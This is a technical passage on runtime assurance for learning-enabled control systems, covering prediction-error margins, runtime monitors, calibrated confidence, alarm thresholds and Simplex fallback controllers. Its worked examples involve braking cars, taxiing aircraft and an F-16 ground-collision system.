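Both methods depend on sensitivities that are hard to establish in advance. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues derive κ from limits on how quickly the robot's motion, the model and the controller can change. Their formula grows exponentially with the length of the run, because a small difference at the start may keep growing. At a growth rate of 0.5 per second, for example, the difference would be about 400 times larger after 12 seconds. The paper lists κ among the settings of each experiment, with values of 0.3 for the 12-second maze runs, 0.6 for the quadcopter and 0.8 for a pendulum. These look more like tuned values than derived limits, and only the maze meets the condition for convergence. The team can also estimate the formula's main constant from data, but this adds another chance of failure.

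Abrupt decisions are a further problem because a slightly larger margin may make a car pass behind a pedestrian instead of in front, which changes the whole run. No finite κ bounds such a jump. Binny and Dixit justify their own assumption for controllers whose constraints vary without abrupt switching. Their theorem is less strict in one respect, because it measures the average change over all runs, and a small increase in the margin may affect the decision in only a few of them.

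But averaging makes the other sensitivity larger. Binny and Dixit argue that the bound changes by no more than the paths do, so this sensitivity is at most 1. That is true if the change in the paths means the largest change in any run, but it can fail if it means the average change. Suppose every run has an error of 0.5 m, and then the error rises to 1.5 m in 6% of them. The average change is 0.06 m, but the 95% bound rises by 1 m. The sensitivity is then about 17, so the product of the two sensitivities is below 1 only if the paths hardly respond to the margin.

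For interactions with people, there are no equations from which to derive the sensitivities. A team can measure the bound at two margins and calculate the slope between them, but the slope may be different elsewhere.

A team can check a finished controller without knowing the sensitivities. It chooses a margin, records new runs with exactly that controller and calculates a bound from them at the confidence it wants. If the bound is no larger than the margin, the margin is valid for that controller under those conditions. The guarantee does not cover the test runs, so the team needs a simulator or a safety driver for them. If the team tries several margins, it should confirm its final choice on data not used to select it. The margin may also stop being valid over time. For example, drivers who learn that a car always yields may start cutting in front of it, and the recorded runs would then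 no longer represent their behavior.

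## Detecting bad predictions while the system runs

The controller's proof can't show when a margin has stopped being valid, so the system needs a runtime monitor, a component that checks during operation whether the predictor is still reliable. Because the true value is rarely available at that point, the monitor has to rely on indirect evidence, such as an unfamiliar image or a forecast that did not come true. These kinds of evidence become available at different times, and each leaves some errors undetected.

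### Unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection tests whether an input resembles the training data. Sharifi and colleagues describe several tools that do this. SelfOracle uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs it. The autoencoder is trained on ordinary images and reconstructs unfamiliar ones less accurately, so a large reconstruction error triggers an alarm. DeepRoad measures how far an image's features are from those of the nearest training image. Such tools can raise an alarm as soon as the image arrives, before the controller acts on the prediction.

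The predictor may read an unfamiliar image correctly and misread a familiar one. In the landing study by Li, Yang and colleagues, the network worked at about half the normal light but failed in nearly normal light when the sun caused glare. A monitor that checked only how far the light was from normal would have raised a false alarm in the dimmer light and missed the failure caused by glare.

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images can therefore be a poor detector of errors. Suppose 50 of 1,000 images are unfamiliar, and the predictor makes dangerous errors on 5 of them and on 10 of the 950 familiar ones. The detector raises 50 alarms, 45 of them unnecessary, and misses 10 of the 15 dangerous errors.

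The predictor's own confidence is another possible signal, but networks can be wrong with high confidence. Methods that use the network's internals, such as which neurons respond to an image, need access that a company may not have if it bought the predictor from a supplier. DeepRoad needs the training images, which the supplier may not share either.

### Disagreement with another sensor or with physics

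A second sensor can provide more direct evidence. Suppose the controller can tolerate a camera overestimate of up to 4 m, and the car also has a radar that is accurate to within 0.5 m. If the camera overstates the distance by more than 4 m, its reading exceeds the radar's by more than 3.5 m. An alarm set at a difference of 3.5 m therefore catches every such error, although it also goes off for some harmless errors between 3 and 4 m. The alarm can react at the next radar reading. However, this check fails if the same cause affects both sensors, such as snow covering the front of the car.

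Without a second sensor, the monitor can compare successive readings. At 20 m/s and ten readings a second, the distance to a stopped obstacle should fall by 2 m each time. If it rises by 3 m, at least one reading is wrong. This check can't detect a constant error, and gradual errors are harder to catch than sudden ones. If the monitor tolerates a discrepancy of 0.5 m per reading, an error that grows by 0.1 m per reading reaches 4 m after four seconds without triggering an alarm.

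### Forecasts that did not come true

A monitor can check a forecast only after the predicted time has passed. It can check shorter forecasts sooner, but these may be accurate even when longer ones are wrong. For example, if a pedestrian is about to turn back, a forecast that they will keep walking straight is accurate only until they turn.

A single miss is little evidence of a problem, because forecast bounds with 95% coverage should miss one time in 20. Suppose the monitor checks eight forecasts a second, counts the misses in successive blocks of 20 and raises an alarm at four. If conditions have not changed and the misses are independent, a block contains at least four misses 1.6% of the time. An hour has 1,440 blocks, so the monitor would raise about 23 false alarms an hour.

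Raising the limit to seven misses reduces false alarms to about one every 20 hours. But seven checks take 0.875 s, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 17.5 m. Real misses tend to cluster, so false alarms would be more frequent than calculated.

The monitor can run one check without waiting for the actual outcome. If two forecast regions for the same moment do not overlap, at least one is wrong, so the monitor can raise an alarm as soon as it has the second. This check cannot detect forecasts that are consistently wrong in the same way.

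### Errors that change the control decision

The checks so far react to the size of an error, whether or not it affects safety. A monitor can instead compare the commands that different readings would produce. At 20 m/s, the braking car with a 5 m margin starts braking at a reading of 55 m. If the camera gives 200 m and the radar 190 m, the car should cruise on either reading. If they give 60 m and 53 m, it should cruise based on the camera but brake based on the radar, so only this smaller disagreement needs an alarm.

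This approach avoids many false alarms but reacts late. An error that begins at 200 m triggers no alarm until the two readings lie on either side of 55 m, when the car may have to brake immediately. If responding to an alarm takes two seconds, the car travels 40 m in that time, so the monitor should instead raise the alarm when the readings lie on either side of 95 m (55 m + 40 m).

The assumptions of a proof also matter at different times. *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues) lists six assumptions behind the safety proof of an underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline. The assumption that the obstacle detector never misses an obstacle matters only while the detector reports nothing. The assumption that it never reports an obstacle that isn't there matters only while it reports one. (The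 formula in the paper swaps these two conditions, but the text explains them correctly.) Monitoring only the assumptions that matter at the moment reduces unnecessary alarms.

### Confidence in the proof's assumptions

A violated assumption does not have to cause an accident, but while all the relevant assumptions hold, the proof guarantees safety. The probability that they all hold is therefore a lower limit on the probability that the system is safe. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, built a monitor on this principle and tested it on a simulated underwater vehicle that had to stay between 10 and 50 m from a pipeline. It checks two assumptions:

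- The vehicle's position and heading are among those for which the proof succeeded. A particle filter tracks many possible states and weights each by how well it fits the sensor readings. The confidence is the share of the weight that falls on states covered by the proof.
- The vehicle moves, and its sensors respond, as the model predicts. A tool called ModelGuard tests whether any allowed values of the model's parameters can explain the last four observations.

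The raw outputs of such monitors are not reliable probabilities, so the team used recorded data to rescale each one. They wanted an assumption given 80% confidence to hold about 80% of the time. The combined confidence is the product of the two rescaled outputs.

If the confidences are 0.9 and 0.8, their product is 0.72. This is the exact probability that both assumptions hold if they fail independently. Otherwise, the true probability can be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.8. Ruchkin and colleagues describe independence as a conservative assumption unless the failures share a cause. In this example, though, a shared cause raises the true probability above 0.72, so the product underestimates it, which is the safer error. A weighted average, which they also tried, is riskier. With confidences of 0.95 and 0.05 and equal weights, it gives 0.5, although the proof almost certainly doesn't apply.

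In each of the 194 test runs, the vehicle headed towards the pipe from 12 to 22 m away and had to turn sharply. A fin had a 33% chance of sticking and limiting the turn. During the first 20 seconds, the monitor repeatedly predicted whether the vehicle would stay within its limits for the next 30 seconds.

The researchers scored each monitor by the probability that it gave a random safe moment higher confidence than a random unsafe one, so guessing scores 0.5. The product scored 0.82, compared with 0.80 for the position monitor and 0.66 for the model monitor, so most of the predictive power came from the vehicle's position. A Bayesian combination scored 0.92, but it required recordings of both monitors working together, whereas separate teams can develop and calibrate the monitors for the product.

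Ruchkin and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the average calibration error of the product, the typical gap between stated confidence and actual frequency. The limit depends on each monitor's worst calibration error. These errors were about 0.41 and 0.32 in the underwater tests, which puts the limit above 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. The measured error was only 0.11, so the theorem does little to explain why the method worked here.

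The team also tried to make the monitors more cautious by penalising overconfidence more heavily during calibration. In the underwater tests, this removed the overconfidence, but the average calibration error rose from 0.11 to 0.31 because the monitor's confidences were now much too low. In a second test, with an underpowered car climbing a hill, the product's overconfidence hardly changed. The researchers suggest using such a monitor as an early warning, not to make the final decision about safety.

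### Predicting unsafe states from images

Some controllers turn camera images directly into steering commands, so there is no distance estimate to check. In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) trained monitors that use recent images and control actions to predict whether such a system will be safe a given number of steps later. Safe meant that a simulated racing car stayed on its track, a pole balanced on a moving cart stayed within 6° of upright, and a small physical car called a donkey car stayed in its lane.

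They compared two designs. A monolithic monitor predicts safety directly. A composite monitor uses one network to forecast what the camera will show, usually in compressed form, and a second network, the evaluator, to assess whether the forecast is safe.

Both designs became less reliable when predicting further ahead, so an alarm that leaves more time to respond is also more likely to miss the danger. On the racing car, the composite monitor with the best overall accuracy classified 18% of unsafe cases as safe at 60 steps ahead and 36% at 180. For a simple monolithic network, the figures were 27% and 54%.

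It is less clear which design is better overall. *How Safe Am I Given What I See?* (Mao, Sobolewski and Ruchkin, 2023), an earlier version of the work, found that composite monitors deteriorated faster at long horizons, while the 2025 paper concludes that monolithic ones do. But even in the 2025 results for the racing car at 180 steps, each of the three composite monitors with a direct monolithic counterpart had a lower F1 score, a common measure of accuracy, than that counterpart. Only a newer composite design beat the monolithic monitors.

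A monitor can also have a high F1 score and still miss many unsafe cases. One cart-pole monitor scored 99.1% at 20 steps but classified almost 20% of unsafe cases as safe. Both figures can be true only if safe cases outnumbered unsafe ones by more than ten to one, so the misses barely affected the score.

The monitors can also give a probability instead of a verdict. Recalibration on recorded data reduced the average calibration error of the simple monolithic network on the racing car from 0.135 to 0.009 at 120 steps. Mao and colleagues then used conformal prediction to bound the remaining error, with an average bound of 0.09 for the racing car. With that bound, a prediction of 90% means that between 81% and 99% of similar cases should end safely, but it doesn't guarantee anything about the particular run in progress. In the 2023 tests, the bound for one type of composite monitor grew from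 0.03 at 20 steps to 0.41 at 200, which is too wide to be useful.

### Forecasting the distance to a violation

Sharifi and colleagues forecast the safety measure itself, such as an aircraft's distance from its 5 m limit while it follows the centreline. Their monitor uses recent outputs of the predictor, recent values of the safety measure and fixed conditions such as cloud cover. It produces a range of possible values for each of the next three seconds, the minimum time they assumed a person needs to take over. An alarm can then depend on the dangerous end of the range instead of the most likely value.

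The paper tested four forecasting networks on 1,996 simulated taxiing runs and 175 short episodes from a driving simulator. To compare forecasts of the dangerous end of the safety measure's range, it used a loss that penalises underestimating the danger 19 times as heavily as overestimating it. The Temporal Fusion Transformer was the most accurate. Its loss, relative to the average size of the safety measure, was 0.005 for the aircraft's position (next best 0.016), 0.158 for its heading (next best 0.296) and 0.098 for the car's position (next best 0.119). The paper concludes that this network was also the best at predicting imminent violations, with acceptable delay and computing needs.

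The method needs recent true values of the safety measure, which for the aircraft come from GPS. Access to these values probably explains part of the method's success. In many of the taxiing runs, the aircraft followed an imaginary line parallel to the centreline and more than 5 m away from it, an error that can be detected from GPS without any forecast. The networks were also trained on the earlier part of each run and tested on the last fifth, so the results don't show how well the monitor would work in conditions it had not encountered.

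### Why most alarms may be false

Tests of monitors usually contain far more failures than normal operation. More than half of the taxiing runs included a position violation in the test period. Dangerous errors should be rare in service, so a much larger share of alarms would be false.

Suppose 1 run in 1,000 contains a dangerous error. The monitor catches 95% of these runs and raises a false alarm in 2% of the others. In 100,000 runs:

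- 100 contain a dangerous error, of which the monitor catches 95 and misses 5.
- 99,900 do not, and 1,998 of them have a false alarm.

Only 95 of the 2,093 alarms, or about 1 in 22, are real, so operators may start to ignore the alarms. If the monitor's false-alarm rate were 0.1% instead of 2%, almost half of the alarms would be real.

A second monitor can reduce false alarms or missed errors, but not both. The following figures assume that it has the same error rates as the first and that the two make mistakes independently. If the system reacts only when both raise an alarm, false alarms fall from 1,998 to about 40, but missed errors rise from 5 to about 10. If it reacts when either raises an alarm, it misses a dangerous error once in 400,000 runs, but false alarms nearly double. Two monitors that use the same camera are unlikely to be independent, so the real gain would be smaller in both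 cases.

It also matters whether an error rate refers to a run or to a single image. A monitor that checks ten images a second makes 600 checks a minute. With a false-alarm rate of 2% per image and independent errors, it is almost certain to raise a false alarm in that time. To keep the chance of a false alarm at 2% for a one-minute run, the rate per image must be about 0.003%.

### Setting the alarm threshold

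Most monitors produce a score, and the designer chooses the score at which to raise the alarm. Conformal prediction can set this threshold so that the monitor misses a new failing run with probability at most δ. The designer collects K runs that ended in a failure and records the highest warning score in each, counting only the time when an alarm could still have helped. The designer then sorts these scores from smallest to largest and uses the one ranked (K+1)δ, rounded down, as the threshold.

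With 99 failing runs and a limit of 5%, the threshold is the fifth smallest score. The team needs at least 19 failing runs, because with fewer the rank is zero and the monitor can meet the limit only by raising an alarm in every run. If failures occur once in 1,000 runs, collecting 99 takes about 99,000 runs, so the team will probably have to cause them deliberately in a simulator. The method does not limit false alarms, so the team has to measure those separately on safe runs and may find that the threshold produces too many.

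The guarantee holds only if future failures resemble the recorded ones, which is least likely in the new conditions that make a monitor necessary. Suppose 30% of failures in service have a cause that was absent from the recordings, such as a dirty lens, and the monitor does not react to it. The share of missed failures then rises from 5% to 33.5%, so in the earlier example about 34 dangerous runs in 100,000 would go undetected instead of 5.

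The evaluators in the 2025 study by Mao and colleagues deteriorated in this way. The team tested them on ordinary images and on 500 forecast images with strong distortions. The share of unsafe images that an evaluator classified as safe rose sharply:

| System | Ordinary images | Distorted images | Distorted images, with adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car | 0.42% | 52.78% | 7.07% |
| Cart-pole | 0.53% | 21.51% | 16.72% |
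| Donkey car | 2.69% | 18.25% | 9.15% |

The adaptation in the last column needs no safety labels. The system makes altered copies of each image, for example by rotating it or changing its contrast, and adjusts the evaluator so that its verdicts on the copies become more confident and consistent. This helped in all three cases. But it can make a wrong verdict more confident, and it changes the evaluator after the team has set the evaluator's threshold.

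Mao and colleagues expect the error bounds on their calibrated probabilities to be wider in unfamiliar runs. However, the width of each bound depends only on the predicted probability and the earlier calibration data. If the monitor wrongly predicts a 99% chance of safety in fog, the bound is as narrow as it would be for the same prediction in clear weather.

An operator can detect some shifts from the alarm rate alone. A monitor that normally raises alarms in 2% of runs should do so about 200 times in 10,000 runs, so 600 alarms would be clear evidence of a change. But a steady alarm rate does not mean the monitor still works, because the rate doesn't include failures the monitor misses.

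## Switching to a fallback controller

An alarm helps only if another controller can take over in time. The usual arrangement, the Simplex architecture, has three parts. The primary controller runs the machine most of the time. The fallback controller is simpler, and engineers have verified that it keeps the machine safe if it takes over in any of a known set of states. The decision module checks the state at regular intervals and selects which controller's command reaches the actuators.

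The decision module must switch while the fallback can still keep the system safe, which means before the state leaves the fallback's invariant set.

Hobbs and colleagues give a simple rule for systems where the fallback controller's invariant set is known. The decision module predicts the state the system would reach in one step under the primary controller's command. If that state is inside the invariant set, the module passes the command on. Otherwise, it substitutes the fallback's command. The system starts inside the set and the fallback never takes it out, so it stays there no matter what the primary controller outputs.

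### Where the car must switch

The braking car needs 50 m to stop from 20 m/s, and its primary controller relies on the camera's estimate of distance. Suppose the decision module has a separate radar that is accurate to within 1 m. It reads the radar every 0.2 s and needs another 0.5 s to detect a fault and command the fallback to brake. In the worst case, one reading is just above the threshold and the module has to wait for the next. The car then travels 20 × (0.2 + 0.5) = 14 m before the fallback commands braking, and the radar may have overstated the distance by 1 m. The threshold must therefore be a reading of

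50 + 14 + 1 = 65 m.

The 50 m already includes the brakes' 0.5 s delay. At 30 m/s the stopping distance is 105 m and the threshold rises to 127 m, so the decision module also needs a reliable speed estimate.

The camera's error does not appear in this sum, so the fallback brakes in time whether the camera overstates the distance by 4 m or by 40 m. If the decision module used the camera instead, a 4 m overestimate could delay braking until the car was 47 m from the obstacle, and the car would hit it at 5.5 m/s (20 km/h).

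The fallback commands braking when the true distance is between 50 and 56 m, so the car stops at most 6 m early, which is a small drawback. But a primary controller with a 5 m margin and a perfect camera brakes at 55 m, so the fallback will sometimes act first even though nothing is wrong.

### Finding the boundary with reachability analysis

Reachability analysis calculates every state a system could be in after a given time, instead of following one predicted path. The 65 m threshold is a small example. If the radar reads r, the car is between r − 1 and r + 1 m from the obstacle. After it travels another 14 m and takes 50 m to stop, it is between r − 65 and r − 63 m away. The whole range must be at or above zero, so r must be at least 65.

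Other uncertainties widen the range. If the brakes may deliver anything from 4.5 to 5.5 m/s², the car could need 54.4 m to stop, and the threshold rises to 69.4 m. There is no such simple formula for a car that also steers, so software encloses the possible states in boxes that are slightly too large. The extra size can cause an unnecessary switch, but the software will not miss a possible collision as long as the model is right.

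A designer can calculate the fallback's whole invariant set in advance, which makes the check during operation very fast, but this calculation is often impossible for complicated systems. The alternative is to simulate the fallback from the next state and check that the system safely reaches a small set of states where it can stay indefinitely, such as standstill. This small set is much easier to find than the whole invariant set. However, Hobbs and colleagues warn that predictions become more sensitive to noise as the simulated path gets longer.

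The fallback can itself be a planner. In one example, a 50 kg spacecraft must stay at least 0.5 km from another. At each one-second step, an optimiser searches for a route from the next state to an orbit that the spacecraft can follow safely without using its thrusters. The primary controller keeps control only while such a route exists.

Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, tested real-time reachability analysis on tenth-scale racing cars, in simulation and on hardware. The decision module ran 20 times a second and had 25 ms each time to calculate where the car could go in the next second if the primary controller's command stayed the same. It enclosed those positions in coarse boxes, then refined the boxes while time remained. If any box touched a wall, an obstacle or the predicted position of another car, the fallback took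 over. The fallback steered towards the largest gap at no more than 0.3 m/s and stopped if anything came within 0.5 m.

The simulations covered three primary controllers, each at three speeds, with two numbers of opponents and with or without obstacles. Five one-minute runs of each combination give 60 runs per controller:

| Primary controller | Runs with a collision, no fallback | Runs with a collision, with fallback |
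|---|---|---|
| Follows a fixed path | 34 | 0 |
| Neural network that steers from camera images | 41 | 12 |
| Steers towards the largest gap | 6 | 10 |

The fallback clearly helped the first two controllers. Musau and colleagues write that collisions also fell for the third, but collisions rose in their figures. All ten collisions with the fallback in use happened at the lowest speed with two opponents, a setting in which the third controller had no collisions without the fallback. The paper does not explain this.

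Two features of the design help explain why collisions remained. The team had not verified the fallback, as the paper acknowledges. The decision module also checked whether the primary controller's command would cause a collision within a second, not whether the fallback could still recover afterwards. One second was roughly enough for these cars, which can stop within that time from speeds of up to 1.5 m/s. At 20 m/s, the full-size car would switch to the fallback only 20 m from the obstacle and hit it at 17 m/s (62 km/h). In later experiments, Musau and colleagues eliminated all collisions by checking much further ahead, but the fallback then drove far more of the time.

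Uncertainty also reduced the neural network's share of control. When the decision module had the car's exact position and allowed for no error in its model of the car, the network was in control 80% of the time. That share fell to 63% when the model's parameters were uncertain by 20%, and to 38% when they were uncertain by 45%. When the car also estimated its position from its sensors, the share at 45% uncertainty was only 1.6%. A fallback with a very cautious boundary can therefore leave the primary controller almost unused.

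### Checking a stored plan instead of verifying the fallback

Verifying a fallback in advance is hard when the machine's equations are nonlinear. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove this requirement. Their decision module always stores one complete plan that it has checked, and neither controller needs a proof. At each step:

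1. The primary controller proposes a command.
2. The fallback controller extends that command into a full plan, which ends with a command that the system can repeat forever.
3. The decision module checks that the plan stays safe under every allowed disturbance. If it does, it replaces the stored plan. If not, or if the check takes too long, the old plan stays.
4. The system carries out the first command of the stored plan and removes it from the plan.

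For the braking car, a plan might be "cruise for 0.1 s, then brake to a stop and hold the brakes". At 53 m from the obstacle, the car can cruise for one more step, to 51 m, and still stop in time. At 51 m, another step would take it to 49 m, too close to stop in time, so the decision module rejects the new plan. The car instead follows the rest of the stored plan, which now begins with braking, and stops 1 m short of the obstacle.

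After the system carries out the first command of a safe plan, the rest of the plan is still safe, as in the proof of recursive feasibility. Only another safe plan can replace it, so the system always has one to follow. This guarantee has little value alone, because a decision module that rejected every new plan would satisfy it. Mehmood and colleagues also prove a second theorem, which they call transparency. Under this theorem, the primary controller is always in control if each of its commands leaves a safe way to continue, the fallback always finds a safe plan where one exists, and the decision module accepts every safe plan.

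They applied the method to simulated groups of F-16s that used imperfect neural networks to avoid one another. In one scenario with 15 aircraft crossing a circle, two collided under the networks alone. With the stored plans, all the aircraft crossed in a pattern that resembled a roundabout, staying at least 1,500 feet apart.

Both theorems assume the current state is known exactly. Suppose the camera reads 53 m when the true distance is 49 m. The decision module accepts the plan to cruise, even though the car is already too close to stop and every stored plan is unsafe. The module should instead accept a plan only if it is safe from every state consistent with the reading, which is how the reachability calculation handled the radar.

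Late detection can also leave the decision module without a usable plan. If a monitor takes 0.5 s to detect that the camera has failed, the module cannot rely on any plan from the last 0.5 s. The plan from before the failure was to cruise for 0.1 s and then brake, but the car has since cruised for 0.5 s, so it is 8 m further along than that plan allowed. An older plan is usable only if it begins with at least 0.5 s of cruising, which adds 10 m to the distance required, as with the radar.

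### What the fallback can rely on

A fallback controller or decision module that reads the same camera as the predictor shares its errors, so both need information that does not come from the predictor.

A second sensor is the most useful, because it lets the fallback run for as long as necessary. But if the radar is good enough for the fallback, the car may not need the camera. Hobbs and colleagues advise against runtime assurance when a simple controller can do the whole job. The camera is justified only if it can do something the radar cannot, such as tell a stopped car from a metal sign at the roadside. The fallback may not need to tell them apart, since it can brake for both, but a car that always braked for signs would be useless.

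The car can follow its last safe plan without a new view of the surroundings, as long as it can track its own movement, for example from its wheels and inertial sensors. The plan becomes out of date if other things move. If the camera fails, a plan to brake before a parked lorry remains valid, but one to pass behind a pedestrian becomes invalid if the pedestrian turns back.

A conservative default replaces the missing input with the worst plausible value. If the remaining sensor has a range of only 40 m, the default can be an obstacle just beyond that range, and the car limits its speed so that it can stop in time. With the delays and the 1 m error above, the highest safe speed v satisfies 1.2v + v²/10 + 1 = 40, which gives 14.6 m/s, or 53 km/h. A conservative default works only if errors in one direction are harmless. No default lane position is safe for steering, because a default that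 is too far left makes the car steer right, even if it is already near the right edge of the lane.

MPC can use a default forecast in the same way. If the learned forecast becomes unreliable because conditions are unlike those in training, the planner can assume that a pedestrian may walk in any direction at up to 2 m/s. After five seconds, the pedestrian could be anywhere within a 10 m radius, an area that may block the whole road. The planner must therefore always keep a plan that would also be allowed under the default forecast. Otherwise, it may switch to the default when no safe plan exists.

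Stopping requires less information than any other fallback, but the controller still needs to know where the road goes. A car that brakes from 20 m/s takes 4.5 s to stop and has to follow any bend in the road during that time.

### Slowing down before stopping

An aircraft taxiing under the control of a camera network can combine these options. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes a Collins Aerospace demonstration in which the network estimates the position of the runway or taxiway centreline. The fallback system has three other ways to estimate how far the aircraft is from that line:

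- A GPS monitor adds up the aircraft's measured velocity over time. This is the preferred source.
- A conventional vision program finds the line from its edges and pattern. It takes over when GPS is unavailable or less accurate, and it also corrects the GPS position.
- An inertial monitor adds up measured accelerations. It starts from the last good estimate and is a last resort when the other two are unavailable.

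A selector uses whichever monitor currently has the highest confidence. A second module then commands the aircraft to travel at normal speed, slow down or halt, based on where it is and where it would come to rest. The team generated both modules automatically from formal specifications, with proofs that they are correct. Another monitor checks whether the camera images resemble the network's training data, which helps determine when the aircraft can return to normal speed after slowing or stopping.

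The slow command reduces the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates. Suppose the aircraft brakes at 2 m/s² and points 5° away from the centreline. From 10 m/s it needs 25 m to stop and drifts 2.2 m sideways. From 5 m/s it needs about 6 m and drifts 0.5 m. If it must stay within 8 m of the centreline, it has to start braking by 5.8 m from the line at 10 m/s, but can wait until 7.5 m at 5 m/s. Slowing down therefore avoids some stops on the runway, where a stationary aircraft can be a hazard.

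The inertial monitor can cover only a short gap, because a constant error of 0.05 m/s² in the measured sideways acceleration becomes a position error of 2.5 m after 10 s and more than 8 m after 18 s. The aircraft has to stop before then.

The team deliberately tested the system with badly trained networks. One was trained only on morning images and had to steer at four in the afternoon. Another was trained only on afternoon images and had to steer at noon. In both cases, the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. Cofer gives no failure or false-alarm rates, so these tests illustrate that the mechanism can work but don't establish how reliable it is.

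Cofer also asks whether monitors and fallbacks can be easier to verify than the network. They probably can for following a taxiway centreline, because the centreline is in a database and GPS can locate the aircraft relative to it. The same method can't detect a baggage cart left on the taxiway, because no database contains the cart's position.

### Intervening too early

Auto GCAS, the system that rescued the unconscious F-16 pilot, has a simple fallback, which is to roll the aircraft until its wings are level and then pull up at 5 g. While the pilot flies, the system keeps predicting the path this manoeuvre would take and compares it with stored terrain data. It takes over when the predicted path, with a safety buffer, would meet the ground, and returns control as soon as the aircraft will clear the terrain. Its information about the aircraft and the terrain does not come from the pilot,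 so the pilot's loss of consciousness could not corrupt that information.

Its designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering. For example, the system must not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, and the pilot can interrupt the manoeuvre or turn the system off. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn it off.

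To find out how early the system could intervene without bothering pilots, researchers in 1995 asked pilots to fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the designers decided that an intervention would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 s before the last possible moment. During the 2016 dive, the aircraft lost more than 9,000 feet in under 10 s. At that rate, it would lose at least 1,350 feet in 1.5 s. Allowances for sensor errors, inaccurate terrain data and delays all have to fit within that window. The braking car's fallback acts at most 6 m, or 0.3 s, before it has to. With a less accurate sensor, whose distance error could reach 20 m, it could brake 44 m early and become a nuisance.

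Auto GCAS is also designed not to activate if a subsystem it depends on has failed. This is reasonable because an alert pilot is usually still flying the aircraft. An unattended machine has no pilot to rely on, so it needs another fallback for when such a subsystem fails.

### When there is nowhere safe to stop

An aeroplane cannot stop in flight as a car or a small helicopter can come to rest, so its fallback usually flies in a circle clear of terrain and other traffic. Mehmood and colleagues suggest non-intersecting circles for a group of fast aircraft, to give people time to intervene. Circling is permanently safe only in a model that leaves out fuel. The designer therefore has to include fuel in the state, as Hobbs and colleagues do for their spacecraft, and the fallback also needs a route to a landing place.

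A stopped car may still be in danger, for example on a railway crossing or in the fast lane of a motorway. Emergency braking is therefore often the wrong response when a fallback controller takes over because of fog. The fallback should be able to drive slowly using simpler sensors until it finds a suitable place to stop, but this makes it more complicated and harder to verify.

When several dangers arise at once, there may be no good option. For example, an aircraft may have to leave its permitted airspace to avoid hitting the ground. Hobbs and colleagues describe one system, the Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture, that has a separate fallback for each danger and deals with the most critical first, as a human pilot would. This keeps each fallback simple, but the system may break one safety rule while obeying another. A combined fallback can look for a manoeuvre that satisfies both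 rules, but it is considerably more complex.

### Switching back and forth

A decision module that returns control as soon as the danger has passed may switch many times a second. If the primary controller accelerates towards an obstacle, the fallback brakes until the car is just inside the boundary, and then the primary controller accelerates again. The switching can wear out the actuators and is unpleasant for passengers, but it does not take the car out of the invariant set if the model and the sensor are accurate.

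Repeated switching can also make a system unstable even if both controllers are stable. Suppose the state consists of two numbers, p and q, which should both be zero. Under controller A, the next p is 0 and the next q is 2p. Under controller B, the next p is 2q and the next q is 0. Either controller alone brings both numbers to zero within two steps. But if they alternate every step, starting with A from p = 1 and q = 0, the state becomes q = 2, then p = 4, then q = 8, and continues to grow. If each controller runs for at least two steps before a switch, the state reaches zero.

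A minimum time in control, called a dwell time, prevents this kind of growth. Suppose both controllers reduce some measure of error in proportion to e^(−λt), but each switch can multiply that measure by up to μ. Switching to the fallback and back can multiply it by μ², so the fallback should stay in control for at least

T = 2 ln(μ)/λ.

With μ = 2 and λ = 0.5 per second, T is 2.8 s. The waiting time should apply only to the return to the primary controller, because delaying the switch to the fallback would move the safety boundary further out.

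Musau and colleagues returned control to the primary controller only after its proposed commands had passed the safety check for 30 consecutive steps, or 1.5 s. Auto GCAS returns control once the aircraft is clear of the ground, while other systems wait for a person to reset them. Safe commands are not enough evidence that a learned predictor is working again, because a controller whose camera still overstates the distance by 4 m will propose sensible commands while the road is clear. The system should also check the camera against an independent source before relying on it again.

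### Faults that affect both controllers

The calculation for the braking car assumes that the radar works when the camera fails. Suppose each fails once in 1,000 hours, for an hour at a time. If the failures are independent, both sensors are down in about one hour in a million. If 5% of each sensor's failures have a cause that also disables the other, such as heavy snow, both are down in about one hour in 20,000. Causes that account for only a small share of each sensor's failures can therefore account for most of the time that both are down, and a more accurate radar would not prevent these shared failures.

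In the taxiing system, glare that causes errors in the neural network could also hide the painted line from the conventional vision program, though it would not affect GPS. A fault in a shared power supply, clock, map or computer can also disable two sources at once. Mehmood and colleagues recommend running the unverified controllers on separate hardware so that a crash in one cannot stop the decision module. They also propose a time limit on each controller, since a program stuck in a loop sends no command for the decision module to reject.

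Controllers can share a weakness in their logic too. In the racing experiments, the controller that did worse with Simplex used the same gap-following method as the fallback. This may be a coincidence, since all the additional collisions came from one combination of speed and opponents. But if a method has led a car into a bad position, a slower version of the same method is a questionable choice for getting it out.

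## Limiting the cost of relying on a wrong forecast

Some forecasts, such as the load forecast used to charge a building's battery, affect a system's running cost but not its safety. Switching to a fallback after every alarm would lose much of the money a good forecast saves. The designer can instead limit how much a bad forecast adds to the bill.

### Consistency and robustness

A controller's cost is usually compared with the lowest cost that any controller could have achieved by knowing the whole future. If that lowest cost is £100 and the controller spends £130, the ratio for that run is 1.3. The competitive ratio is the highest such ratio over all possible runs.

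A controller is β-consistent if its competitive ratio is at most β when the forecasts are perfect, and γ-robust if the ratio is at most γ no matter how bad the forecasts are. A controller that follows the forecast completely is 1-consistent, but a bad enough forecast can make its ratio arbitrarily large. A controller that ignores the forecast is robust but gains nothing from a good one.

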